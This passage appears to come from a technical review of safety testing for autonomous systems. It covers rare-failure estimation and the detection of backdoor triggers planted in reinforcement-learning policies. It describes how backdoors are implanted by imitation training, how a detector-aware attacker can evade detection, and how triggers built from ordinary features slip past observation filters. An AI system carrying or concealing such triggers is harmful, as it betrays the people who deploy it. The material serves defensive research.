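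The researchers then tried Nvidia's DriveSim, an industrial simulator with detailed physics and graphics. After 265,450 steps that needed little computation, they found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 135,000 steps would take about two weeks. The same simple formula controlled the car, so the trial showed that the search can run on such a simulator but did not measure how well it would do against commercial driving software.

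In this method, information passes only from the faster simulator to the slower one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes a program that passes it in both directions. The program counts how often it has tried each move in each state. It switches to the slower simulator after enough familiar moves, and returns to the faster one when it reaches unfamiliar states. It also uses what it learns from the slower simulator to correct its model of the faster one.

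The method was tested on a four-by-four grid, where the search program tries to intercept another agent. Only the more detailed simulator, which takes more computation to run, includes puddles, where an attempted move succeeds 20% of the time. Early in the search, the program found up to six times as many failures per sample as a program that used only the detailed simulator. The advantage disappeared once both programs had learned the grid. So far this is a demonstration of the idea, and the method as built cannot handle continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle.

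Either approach can miss a failure that the low-fidelity simulator cannot reproduce. If that simulator doesn't model glare, for example, a search in it will never find a crash caused by glare, and the tester may use all the available testing time on other crashes. Koren and Nassar's group accept this bias because they want to find one likely and instructive failure. They warn that it could make an estimate of the total failure rate much too low.

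### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to account for all failures in proportion to how common they are. With plain random sampling, the typical error relative to the true rate p, after N runs, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes about N = 10⁸ runs. About a hundred of those runs end in failure, and the number of failures determines the estimate's accuracy.

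Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of runs. If low sun occurs in one crossing out of a thousand, and the tester makes it occur in half of them, each failure in low sun counts as 0.002 of a failure.

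Suppose the tester finds a way of sampling in which the car fails in 10% of runs, and all these failures have the same weight. They are now 100,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, so each counts as 10⁻⁵. The tester only has to measure a share of 10% to within a tenth of its value:

√(0.9 / (0.1 × n)) = 0.1

n = 900

The tester runs 900 simulations instead of 100 million and still gets about 90 failures, nearly as many as before, without the long wait.

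Real gains are smaller, because nobody knows in advance where the failures are and the weights are never all equal. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to recognise dangerous scenes, then find the most probable points in the region the network marks as dangerous and sample around them. In one test, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the tested car while another follows close behind. The crash rate was about two in 100,000, and estimating it to within 20% took 179,000 runs instead of 431,000, only 2.4 times fewer.

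They reduced the number of samples far more with a program that classifies traffic signs. Estimating its error rate on noisy images to within 10% took 419,000 samples instead of 18.2 million, or 43 times fewer. For rarer errors, the reduction exceeded 600 times, although they calculated how many samples plain sampling would need instead of running it. Finding the points to sample around took 72 hours, so the method makes little sense when failures are fairly common.

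A sampler that misses a group of failures can also produce an estimate that is precise but wrong. Suppose half of the car's failures involve cyclists and half involve low sun, and the altered simulation produces many cyclists but almost no low sun. The estimate will probably settle near half the true failure rate. Because it is stable and its apparent error is small, the tester will have no obvious reason to doubt it.

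### A ladder of less rare events

When failures are so rare that the tester has no examples to start from, it helps to approach them in stages. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use a method called multilevel splitting. Let f(x) be a safety score such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. A crash is rare, but coming within five metres is less so, and some of the runs that come within five metres come within three. The probability of a crash is then a product:

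P(crash) = P(gap < 5 m) × P(gap < 3 m | gap < 5 m) × … × P(crash | gap < last level)

If there are six levels and each is reached from the one before with a probability of one in ten, the crash rate is 10⁻⁶, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten.

The tester runs a batch of random scenes, discards the safest and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. A sampling procedure makes small random changes to each copy and keeps them in proportion to how plausible the new scene is, as long as its score stays below the current level. The cycle then repeats with a stricter level. If all runs were independent, 5,400 runs at each of the six levels, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. In practice, the method needs more runs because each change requires a new simulation and the copies resemble one another.

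Norden and his co-authors applied this method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure in 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. The estimated failure rate depends on their model of how people drive on highways.

Neural bridge sampling refines the ladder. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the sharp levels with a gradual preference for danger. If γ is the score that counts as a failure, a scene x with a safer score gets the weight

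ρₖ(x) = ρ₀(x) × exp(−βₖ (f(x) − γ))

where ρ₀(x) is its probability density in the ordinary environment. Scenes that already fail keep their full weight. At the first rung β is zero, so the method samples ordinary scenes. As β rises, safe scenes become scarcer in the sample. A scene three points above the failure score keeps 5% of its weight at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 2.

At each rung, the method also estimates which small changes to a scene would lower its safety score fastest, and moves the samples in that direction while still favouring plausible scenes. The failure rate is the product of the ratios between neighbouring rungs, multiplied by a final correction. To estimate each ratio, the method compares both rungs with an intermediate distribution, the "bridge". This works best when the samples from the two rungs overlap, so the method trains a neural network to reshape each set into a common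 form.

Sinha and colleagues tried the method on two learned drivers in CarRacing, a simulated racing task in which the driver sees only images. Twenty-four numbers determine the shape of the track. AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer had almost the same average reward (903 and 899). Counting a reward of 150 or less as a failure, the researchers estimated failure rates of about 25 in a million for AttentionAgentRacer and 9.5 for WorldModelRacer, so the driver with the slightly lower average failed less than half as often.

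They gave each method the same number of simulations and repeated the estimate ten times. The table shows the mean squared relative error, where 1 means that a typical error was as large as the failure rate itself:

| Method | MountainCar | AttentionAgentRacer | WorldModelRacer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Multilevel splitting | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Neural bridge sampling | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

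Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 48% and 35% for neural bridge sampling on the two racing drivers. The estimates are good enough to tell the drivers apart but still rough. The true rates are also uncertain, since two million plain runs at these rates would contain only about 50 failures for one driver and 19 for the other. The racing figures therefore include only the scatter between repeated estimates and would not show a consistent error in one direction.

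MountainCar is a simpler task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified its controller for a range of starting positions, always with the car at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, and the controller failed 16 times in a million. The failures lay in an oddly shaped region of starting conditions, and multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling at finding them.

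### Learning from a policy's weaker versions

The methods so far need a score for how close each run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues knew only whether each run failed. Their simulated humanoid fell so rarely that learning its weaknesses from its own falls would have taken more episodes than training it did.

The researchers used the training record instead. Earlier versions of a policy fall more often than the final version, and if both fall from similar starting positions, the earlier falls show where the final version is weak. For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure had added to the policy's actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the other three.

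To look for a failure of the final policy, they draw 10,000 starting positions at random and use the network to predict the risk of each, which takes almost no computation. They then simulate only the position with the highest predicted risk, and repeat the process until the humanoid falls. The predicted probabilities needn't be accurate as long as they rank the starting positions reasonably well.

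Finding a failure took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Compared agent by agent, the median reduction was about 3,100-fold. Running time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Another test used a simulated racing car, with the shape of the track as the starting condition and any collision with a wall as a failure. The median there fell from 1,000 episodes to five, and the median reduction was 198-fold.

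The same network can guide importance sampling. The researchers accept a random starting position with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weight the resulting failures to compensate. A position with a predicted risk of 4% has a 20% chance of selection, while one with a risk of 0.25% has a 5% chance. A failure at the first position therefore counts a quarter as much as a failure at the second. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

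A developer can also use such estimates to decide which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. Plain testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it could not distinguish among those 36. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version over three times as reliable as choosing by plain testing. This version was not the last one trained, since reliability rose and fell during training even while the policy learned to earn more reward.

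The prediction becomes unreliable when the final policy fails in ways that earlier versions did not. If early versions fall because they lean too far forward, and training fixes this but leaves rare falls from a twisted ankle, the network will keep selecting the wrong starting positions. A simpler method, repeating the exact starts that caused failures in training, can also miss failures because the policy may have learned to handle those starts but not similar ones. This method found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided estimate, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

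A buyer usually can't use this approach, because it needs training records. If an attacker modified the policy after training, even the original developer's records would contain no evidence of the trigger.

### Failures that only an adversary would cause

Adaptive stress testing and the methods for estimating failure rates all rely on a model of what ordinarily happens. This is an advantage for natural failures because it directs effort to the crashes most likely to hurt someone. Norden and colleagues point out that many of the failures human drivers could physically cause are extremely improbable, and call these "much less relevant" to safety than likelier ones. A well-chosen trigger belongs to this category until an adversary uses it.

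In adaptive stress testing, a crash caused by the braking pattern that appears by chance in one crossing out of a hundred million scores ln 10⁻⁸ ≈ −18.4. A natural failure with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, so the reward steers the search program towards the natural failure. If the developer fixes that failure, the program favours the next most likely one. The trigger scores highest only when the policy has no likelier failure left. A triggered crash still scores higher than no crash, so the program might find one during the search, but it concentrates increasingly on ordinary behaviour as it learns.

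An estimate of the failure rate can be accurate even if it misses the trigger. If natural failures have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the trigger adds 10⁻⁸, the true total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. A sampler that never produces the braking pattern will return about 1.00 × 10⁻⁶. The error is 1%, within the 10% the tester was aiming for, even though an adversary could cause the crash that the sampler missed at will.

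The search by Uesato and colleagues has the same limit, since it only considers starting conditions drawn from the policy's training distribution. Sinha and colleagues likewise assume that every failure lies within their model of the operating environment. They expected malicious actors to have little interest in their method, since such actors can look for a way to cause a crash without estimating how often it would happen by chance.

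Removing the likelihood term from the reward turns adaptive stress testing into falsification. But a search that ignores likelihood will find far too many crashes, because an oncoming driver can always ram the car and no policy could prevent every such crash. To look for triggers this way, the tester has to decide what an adversary could realistically do, and then separate the crashes that a clean policy would have avoided from those that would happen under any policy.

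## The case that the same search can find planted triggers

A defender who suspects that a policy has a hidden trigger can drop the likelihood term from adaptive stress testing and reward the search program for making the policy perform badly. The program may then find the trigger, if there is one, before the adversary uses it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explained why this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When two agents learn at the same time, each has to adapt to changes in the other. But developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it, and a frozen policy is simply part of the other agent's environment. In terms of the STEP function from earlier,

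STEP_adv(s, a) = STEP(s, a, π(s))

where a is the adversary's move and π(s) is the suspect policy's action in the same state. The defender can therefore use any standard method of training or planning, without seeing inside the policy.

### What a query gives the defender

Each query runs one candidate sequence of adversary moves against the suspect policy. At the intersection, for example, an oncoming car might brake for half a second, release the brake and brake again. The defender sees the policy's steering and acceleration at every step, and its final return.

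The defender can also repeat the sequence to check whether a crash was bad luck, or change one move to see whether the crash still happens. A query can start from any saved state, such as one where the car is ten metres from the junction. Chen and colleagues use this to cover triggers that come late in a run.

If the policy has a memory, the saved state has to include it. Suppose the defender returns the cars to their positions after the first two moves of a three-move trigger but leaves the policy's memory blank. The policy then sees only the third move, and the trigger doesn't work. A defender who can't save the memory has to replay the run from the beginning.

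When a query causes a failure, the defender learns only that this sequence can cause one. The planted sequence may be different, and the policy may have a second trigger that the search never tested. The defender also doesn't learn whether anyone intended the failure or when an adversary might use it. A harmless response is even weaker evidence, because it covers only that sequence from that starting state.

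Chen and colleagues write the defender's goal as finding the adversary moves a₁ to a_T that maximise the expected value of

−r₁ − γr₂ − γ²r₃ − … − γ^(T−1) r_T

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the suspect policy's own rewards.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

The first tests of this idea used policies with triggers planted by the method in *BACKDOORL* (2021), which attacks agents in two-player games. The attacker collects two kinds of episodes. In one, an expert plays against an ordinary opponent. In the other, an agent that fails as fast as possible plays against an opponent that performs the trigger. A single network learns to imitate both, so it plays well until it sees the trigger. Further training on ordinary play weakened the planted behaviour but did not fully remove it.

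In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believed was the first way to detect such policies. They train a probing opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward. They tested this on games between simulated robots in MuJoCo. In one game, Run to Goal, two robots start face to face and each tries to be first across the finish line on the far side. The robots are either four-legged Ants, which take eight motor commands per step, or Humanoids, which take 17.

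In each training episode, the opponent first makes a fixed number of moves, ten in the Humanoid games and 40 for the Ant, then stays passive for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. The wait is necessary because a triggered policy's total reward looks clearly abnormal only after about 40 steps. The opponent gets a bonus of 1,000 if the result counts as a trigger and a penalty of 1,000 if it doesn't.

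For Humanoids, a fall counts as a trigger. For Ants, the researchers use an unusually large loss, meaning the suspect's total reward with the sign reversed. They first record 500 losses against a passive opponent, then set the threshold at

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those losses from their own median. If the median loss is 20 and the MAD is 5, the threshold is about 50. For losses that follow a bell curve, this is four standard deviations above the middle.

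Whether a trigger works can depend on where the robots start. Guo and colleagues therefore train many separate opponents, each in an environment with a different random seed, and flag the policy if any of them succeeds.

The lowest detection rates after 2,000 rounds of training were 11.6% on Ant and 36.6% on Humanoid. Backdoors that made the policy stand still or move at random were harder to find than those that made it fail quickly. Even at a detection rate of 11.6%, 38 independent attempts would give a 99% chance of finding the backdoor at least once.

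The method flagged all of the backdoored policies, 50 for each game and type of robot, and none of an equal number of clean ones. With no false alarms among 50 clean policies, the false alarm rate in each game is below about 6% by the rule of three. This is useful, but a buyer screening hundreds of policies would want a tighter bound.

After finding a trigger, Guo and colleagues take the runs in which the policy failed and search for actions that would have earned more reward. They then train the policy to copy these corrected runs together with ordinary good ones. The retrained policies won at least 3% more often than policies repaired by the earlier method of further training. Retraining requires access to the policy's weights, which many buyers don't have.

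They also tried an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the policy to fail slowly enough to stay below the detector's threshold. This attacker evaded detection in all four games, but the planted behaviour became much less effective. In three of the games, the triggered policy failed barely more often than a clean one. They acknowledge that a better attack might evade the detector without this loss of effectiveness.

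### Detection as a planning problem

A probing opponent changes its behaviour gradually during training, so it can settle on moves that slightly lower the suspect's return and never get near the trigger. Plan2Cleanse, a method Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, treats detection as a planning problem instead. It searches over sequences of moves without training an opponent, using Monte Carlo tree search, which adaptive stress testing also uses.

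Each round of the search follows the tree's existing branches from the starting state to a point where it can add a new move. The program simulates that move and the suspect's response, then continues the run to estimate what would follow. Finally, it updates the score of every move on that path.

An oncoming car can accelerate or brake by any amount, so the program can't list every possible move. It divides the range of moves into regions around the ones it has tried. Each region, called a Voronoi cell, contains all the moves closer to one tried move than to any other. With a set probability, the program picks the next move at random from the whole range. Otherwise, it picks at random from the region around the best move so far. As it tries more moves in a promising area, the regions there become smaller and the search finer.

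Instead of averaging the results that followed each move, as ordinary tree search does, the program keeps the worst outcome for the suspect policy:

Q(s, a) = −r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the suspect's reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all the moves the program has tried from s′. The formula uses a maximum because a trigger may need one particular continuation out of hundreds, and the harmless ones would lower an average.

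### A small tree by hand

Suppose the search controls the pedals of an oncoming car at the intersection. A move is a number from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration), and a sequence has two moves. The suspect policy earns 1 for a step of normal progress, less if it slows down, and −10 for a crash. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Round | First move | Second move | Policy's rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
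| 1 | +0.4 | steady speed | 1, then 1 | −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9 |
| 2 | −0.6 | steady speed | 0.5, then 1 | −0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | steady speed | 0.4, then 1 | −0.4 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.3 |
| 4 | −0.8 | +0.9 | 0.4, then −10 | −0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.6 |

The program picks its first two moves at random from the whole range. The boundary between their regions lies halfway between them, at −0.1. The braking move scores higher, so the program picks its third move from that move's region, between −1 and −0.1, and gets −0.8. This move scores slightly higher still, and its region runs from −1 to −0.7.

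In round 4, the program follows the best branch and tries a second move from there. The oncoming car brakes hard and then accelerates, and the suspect policy drives into the cross traffic. The score of the first move (−0.8) rises from −1.3 to 8.6.

If nine other visits to this branch had each scored −1.3, the average over all ten would be −0.31, and the crash would hardly stand out. The maximum would still be 8.6, so the program would keep returning to hard braking followed by acceleration.

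Keeping the maximum also preserves flukes. If the crash happened only because a simulated van ran a red light, the branch would still score 8.6. The program therefore replays its best sequences before it accepts them. A defender might run −0.8 followed by +0.9 twenty times from the same start. The sequence would be a credible trigger if nineteen runs crashed, while a single crash would suggest bad luck. Even a credible trigger may not match the planted one exactly, because the attacker may have trained the policy to respond to full braking and full acceleration, and −0.8 and +0.9 may be close enough to set it off.

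### Results on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Run to Goal, with ten backdoored policies each for Ant and Humanoid. They planted the triggers by the same imitation method, mixing 2,000 ordinary episodes with 500 poisoned ones. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random sequences. They ran each search method with 500 seeds and at most 1,000 episodes per seed.

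| Search method | Detection rate, Humanoid | Detection rate, Ant | Average steps per trigger, Humanoid | Average steps per trigger, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (Plan2Cleanse) | 0.997 | 0.946 | 46 | 384 |
| Learned opponent (PolicyCleanse) | 0.609 | 0.595 | 765 | 1,296 |
| Random moves | 0.030 | 0.586 | Not reported | Not reported |

The learned opponent would do better with more time. Chen and colleagues note that its developers reported about 80% on Humanoid with 3,000 episodes. A defender can also repeat the search, and at a detection rate of 0.609, five independent attempts would find a trigger 99% of the time. The advantage of tree search on these policies is therefore largely that it needs less computation, unless the learned opponent fails at every seed on some policies, which an average over ten policies could hide.

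The step counts may not show how long the search takes to find a first trigger. The search on Humanoid used sequences of ten moves, so 46 steps are fewer than five sequences. It would be surprising to find one that fast when random moves so rarely work. The average may include many variants that the search found close to the first trigger.

The detection rate stayed close to 1 even with a less informative reward, given only at the end of each game as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Random noise in the reward also made little difference, and it caused no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

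On Humanoid, the average distance between a found trigger and the planted one was 2.51, against 3.70 between the planted trigger and ordinary movements. On Ant, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. The found triggers were about a third closer to the planted one than ordinary movements were on Humanoid, and about a fifth closer on Ant. This suggests that the search found something related to the planted trigger, but it rarely recovered the trigger itself.

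None of the experiments involved a driving task or a physical robot. The other experiments used Atari video games and a simulated radio network, where the detection rate fell to 0.735 for the backdoors that responded least often. Every search ran in the same simulator in which the trigger worked, so it could always try the planted sequence. The policies also came from known methods of attack, whereas a defender with a policy from an unknown source would know neither the method of attack nor whether the trigger works in the simulator.

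### Why random moves work on Ant

On Ant, random moves found a trigger almost as often as the learned opponent did. If every episode had the same chance h of success, then

1 − (1 − h)^1,000 = 0.586

h ≈ 0.0009

or about one episode in 1,100. The same calculation for Humanoid gives one in 33,000.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the Ant's range of motion is more constrained, so random movements are more likely to set off the backdoor. The Ant also has fewer motor commands than the Humanoid, eight compared with 17, which should have the same effect. If a trigger required each command to be in the correct half of its range for one step, random moves would set it off once in 256 tries with the Ant, but only once in about 131,000 with the Humanoid.

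But the Ant search used sequences of 60 moves, and random moves would almost never reproduce a particular sequence of that length, so the backdoored Ant must fail in response to a wide range of movements. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in Sumo, a game in which each Humanoid robot tries to stay standing until the other falls. A probing opponent that had barely begun training could often set off the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the policy had fitted its good behaviour so closely to ordinary opponents that almost any other behaviour from an opponent could make it fail.

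The threshold for Ant could also have produced some false triggers. If losses followed a bell curve, about three random episodes in 100,000 would exceed it by chance, so about 3% of searches with 1,000 episodes would report a trigger. Real losses may have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. But the same procedure reported no triggers on clean policies, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 58.6%.

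A backdoor that responds to many movements is easier for a defender to find, but a careful attacker could run the same random search before releasing the policy and retrain it if the backdoor went off too often. Humanoid, where random moves nearly always failed, is therefore probably the more informative test.

### Searching image classifiers for triggers

In *REStore*, Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024) used a rare-event method to find triggers in image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. The method, importance splitting, is closely related to the multilevel splitting that Norden and colleagues applied to highway driving. It required only the classifier's outputs, and in the most restricted case only its top label. With it, they could assess whether a backdoor was present, reconstruct its trigger and clean new images before passing them to the classifier. They tested it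 on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces.

*DeBackdoor* also searches for triggers using only a classifier's outputs. It scores each candidate trigger by a smoothed version of the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Smoothing can make small improvements easier for the search to follow.

These results are for classifiers, not control policies. A tester can try a candidate patch on a classifier by adding it to a thousand stored photographs and reading the labels. A control policy's response can depend on everything that has happened in the run, so testing each candidate sequence takes at least one simulation.

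### Planted triggers and natural weaknesses

A trigger counts as valid if it leads to a low return, whether or not someone planted it. Guo and colleagues argue that the triggers they found were not natural weaknesses, because their method found none in clean policies and most of those it did find resembled the planted ones. The resemblance is weaker on Ant, where the planted trigger lies on the boundary between ordinary movements and the ones the search found. Chen and colleagues also ran their full procedure on clean policies and found no triggers.

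Experiments by Gleave and colleagues suggest that a search can find weaknesses even in clean policies. The experiments used published policies that nobody had tampered with. To make these policies robust, other researchers had trained them for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained the new adversaries for 20 million steps.

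In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the published runner, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that it could not see what the adversary was doing. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. The same change hurt the runner against an ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. So seeing the adversary caused the runner to fall. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

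To a defender, this looks very much like a trigger, because a particular sequence of movements makes a competent policy fall while random movements do not.

A likely reason the searches found nothing on clean policies is that they tried so few moves. A thousand sequences of ten moves come to about 10,000 moves, while the adversaries trained for about 20 million steps and could act throughout the game. The type of game doesn't explain the result, because Guo's group tested You Shall Not Pass itself, and Run to Goal differs from it only in how a robot wins. A clean result is less surprising for Ants. In Sumo, Gleave and colleagues found Ants much less vulnerable than Humanoids, perhaps because an adversary has fewer joints with which to influence what its opponent sees.

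The checks on clean policies therefore show that a short search finds planted triggers sooner than natural weaknesses. This is expected because the attacker trained the policy to fail quickly. But a defender looking for a rarer trigger will search for longer, which makes finding natural weaknesses more likely too. The defender should also run the longer search on clean policies, because a false alarm rate measured over 1,000 episodes is a poor estimate of the rate over a million.

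### What to do with a find

A defender should hold back the policy whether or not someone planted the weakness. Gleave and colleagues needed only black-box access and about eight hours on four processor cores to train an adversary, so anyone who can query the policy at that scale might find the same weakness.

Whether a weakness is natural or planted matters more once it has been found. A natural weakness calls for better training, and perhaps a warning to other developers who used the same method. A planted trigger means that someone in the supply chain is hostile or compromised, so the defender has reason to distrust everything else from that source, including parts of the policy that passed every test.

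Running the same sequence on an independently sourced policy that does the same job can help distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary failure. If both policies fail, the cause is probably a common weakness or an impossible situation. If only the suspect policy fails, a planted trigger becomes more likely, although that policy may simply be worse.

Such a comparison is particularly important for driving. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss because, in a cooperative activity such as driving, an adversary may be able to exploit even the best possible policy. The defender could therefore score a sequence by

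(return of the reference policy) − (return of the suspect policy)

If an oncoming car swerves into the tested car and both the suspect and reference policies crash, each gets a return of −100. The difference is zero, so the search moves on to other scenarios. In another scenario, the oncoming car brakes, releases and brakes again. If the reference policy crosses safely for a return of 1 and the suspect crashes, the difference is 101. This score requires a reference policy, and a reference with the same trigger would crash too, which would hide the problem.

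The defender should also check whether the adversary caused the failure physically or through the policy's observations. One way is to hide the adversary from the policy. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a different setup, in which a simulated human and a robot carry boxes on opposite sides of a road that neither may cross, so the human can influence the robot only through what the robot observes. Either method can rule out a shove or a blocked path, but neither can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness, since triggers and weaknesses can both act through observations.

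A defender who retrains the policy has to search it again. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's success rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries had to trip the runner by lying in its way, which suggests the retraining fixed part of the problem.

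A buyer with only black-box access can't retrain the policy and may have to reject it. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the policy but replacing its action whenever an opponent's move comes close to a trigger the search has found. This protects only against triggers that resemble those already found.

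## The case for learning normal behaviour and blocking the rest

Some researchers propose defences that don't require finding the trigger. The defender runs the suspect policy in a clean environment, known to contain no triggers or tampering, and records its normal observations and actions. Once the policy is in service, a program between it and the world removes or overrides anything that doesn't fit the normal pattern.

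For the intersection car, the records might cover 10,000 ordinary crossings. If an oncoming car later performs the planted braking pattern, the program only has to detect that the scene, or the intersection car's response to it, differs from the records. It doesn't have to identify the pattern as a trigger.

### Filtering what the policy sees

In 2022 Bharti and colleagues proposed a filter that changes the observation before it reaches the policy. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate the method and apply it to mobile phone networks. The defender needs only black-box access and some clean data:

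1. Run the policy in a clean environment and collect n observations, each a list of D numbers.
2. Subtract the average observation and compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Find the directions in which the observations vary most (the leading eigenvectors of that matrix) and keep the first d of them. One rule is to stop where the variation drops most sharply from one direction to the next.
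4. In operation, project every new observation onto the kept directions, add the average back, and give the policy the result.

If m is the average observation and the columns of U are the kept directions, the policy receives

ŝ = m + U Uᵀ(s − m)

instead of the true observation s. The method assumes that normal observations vary in relatively few ways and that a trigger lies outside them. The distance between s and ŝ can also serve as an alarm.

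### The filter by hand

Suppose the car has two readings of an oncoming vehicle's speed, one from a camera and one from radar, in metres per second. The defender collects four clean observations: (8, 8), (12, 12), (9.5, 10.5) and (10.5, 9.5). Their average is (10, 10). Each reading has the same variance, and the two readings have a positive covariance:

variance = (4 + 4 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 2.125

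covariance = (4 + 4 − 0.25 − 0.25) / 4 = 1.875

The variance is 2.125 + 1.875 = 4 along the direction in which both readings rise together, and 2.125 − 1.875 = 0.25 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The defender keeps only the first direction, so the filter replaces each reading with the average of the two.

Now let the true speed be 11, and let an adversary tamper with the readings in three different ways:

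| Trigger | Readings with the trigger | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Camera +3, radar −3 | (14, 8) | (11, 11) |
| Camera +3 | (14, 11) | (12.5, 12.5) |
| Camera +3, radar +3 | (14, 14) | (14, 14) |

The filter completely removes the disagreement between the sensors, but only partly removes the change to the camera reading alone. A trigger that raises both readings together passes through unchanged because it looks like a faster car.

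The filter also discards real information. If the readings are 14 and 8 because one sensor is faulty, the policy receives two readings of 11, which show no sign of the fault. The filter may remove rare hazards in the same way. A child running into the road appears in so few clean recordings that she adds little to the variance, so a filter on camera images might blur her out.

### What the guarantee promises

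Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose under attack. As Uddin and colleagues restate it,

V* − V_filtered ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the best expected return without an attack, and V_filtered is the expected return of the filtered policy while the adversary uses the trigger. Each λ is the variance in one discarded direction, and ε is the error from estimating the directions with limited data. L is an upper limit on how fast the policy's output changes with its observation.

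The proof assumes that the whole trigger lies in the discarded directions and that the backdoored policy acts optimally on normal states. It also requires a finite L, clean data, and triggered observations of bounded size. The number of clean observations needed grows with D, and halving ε requires about four times as many.

Even when all this holds, the limit can be too loose to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100. In the two-sensor example, the discarded variance is 0.25, so the first term is

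L × 10,000 × √0.25 = 5,000 × L

The limit is informative only if L is below 0.02. But the trigger that drives the sensors apart has a length of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, so a policy whose output moves from 0 to 1 in response must have an L of at least 1/4.24 ≈ 0.24. The formula then allows a loss of about 1,200, when the largest possible loss is 100. A defender can tighten the limit by keeping more directions, but an attacker can hide a trigger in each added direction.

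### Triggers made of ordinary things

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) challenged the assumption that a trigger lies outside normal variation in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out tiles. Bharti's group had used a three-by-three-pixel white square in a corner of the screen as the trigger, and the filter removed it.

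Vyas and his co-authors used a missing tile as the trigger instead. Tiles vanish throughout the game, so a gap looks like ordinary data, but the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible. The filter left the gap in place, and the policy's score did not recover. Collecting more clean observations didn't help, and with 32,768 of them, changing how many directions the filter kept made little difference.

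A braking pattern at an intersection could work the same way. Oncoming cars brake and release their brakes all the time, so an attacker could build a rare sequence from common movements.

Uddin and colleagues measured how much the trigger's direction matters. Their policies help control a mobile phone network. Each observation holds 160 numbers (eight measurements over 20 time steps), and the policy chooses between an action that maintains service quality and one that degrades it. They estimated the normal directions from 2,048 clean observations and kept 20 of those directions.

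In the main test, they removed the part of each trigger that lay in the normal directions before using it. The filter then restored all the lost return for four methods of planting a backdoor, which is close to what the construction of the test implies. They also tried the same triggers without removing anything:

| Attack method | Trigger's size outside the normal directions, relative to its full size | Lost return recovered |
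|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The alarm threshold was the 99th percentile of the clean distances, so about 1% of clean observations would set off the alarm. For the last three attacks in the table, the distance was little better than chance at telling triggered observations from clean ones. Some triggered observations looked more normal than clean ones.

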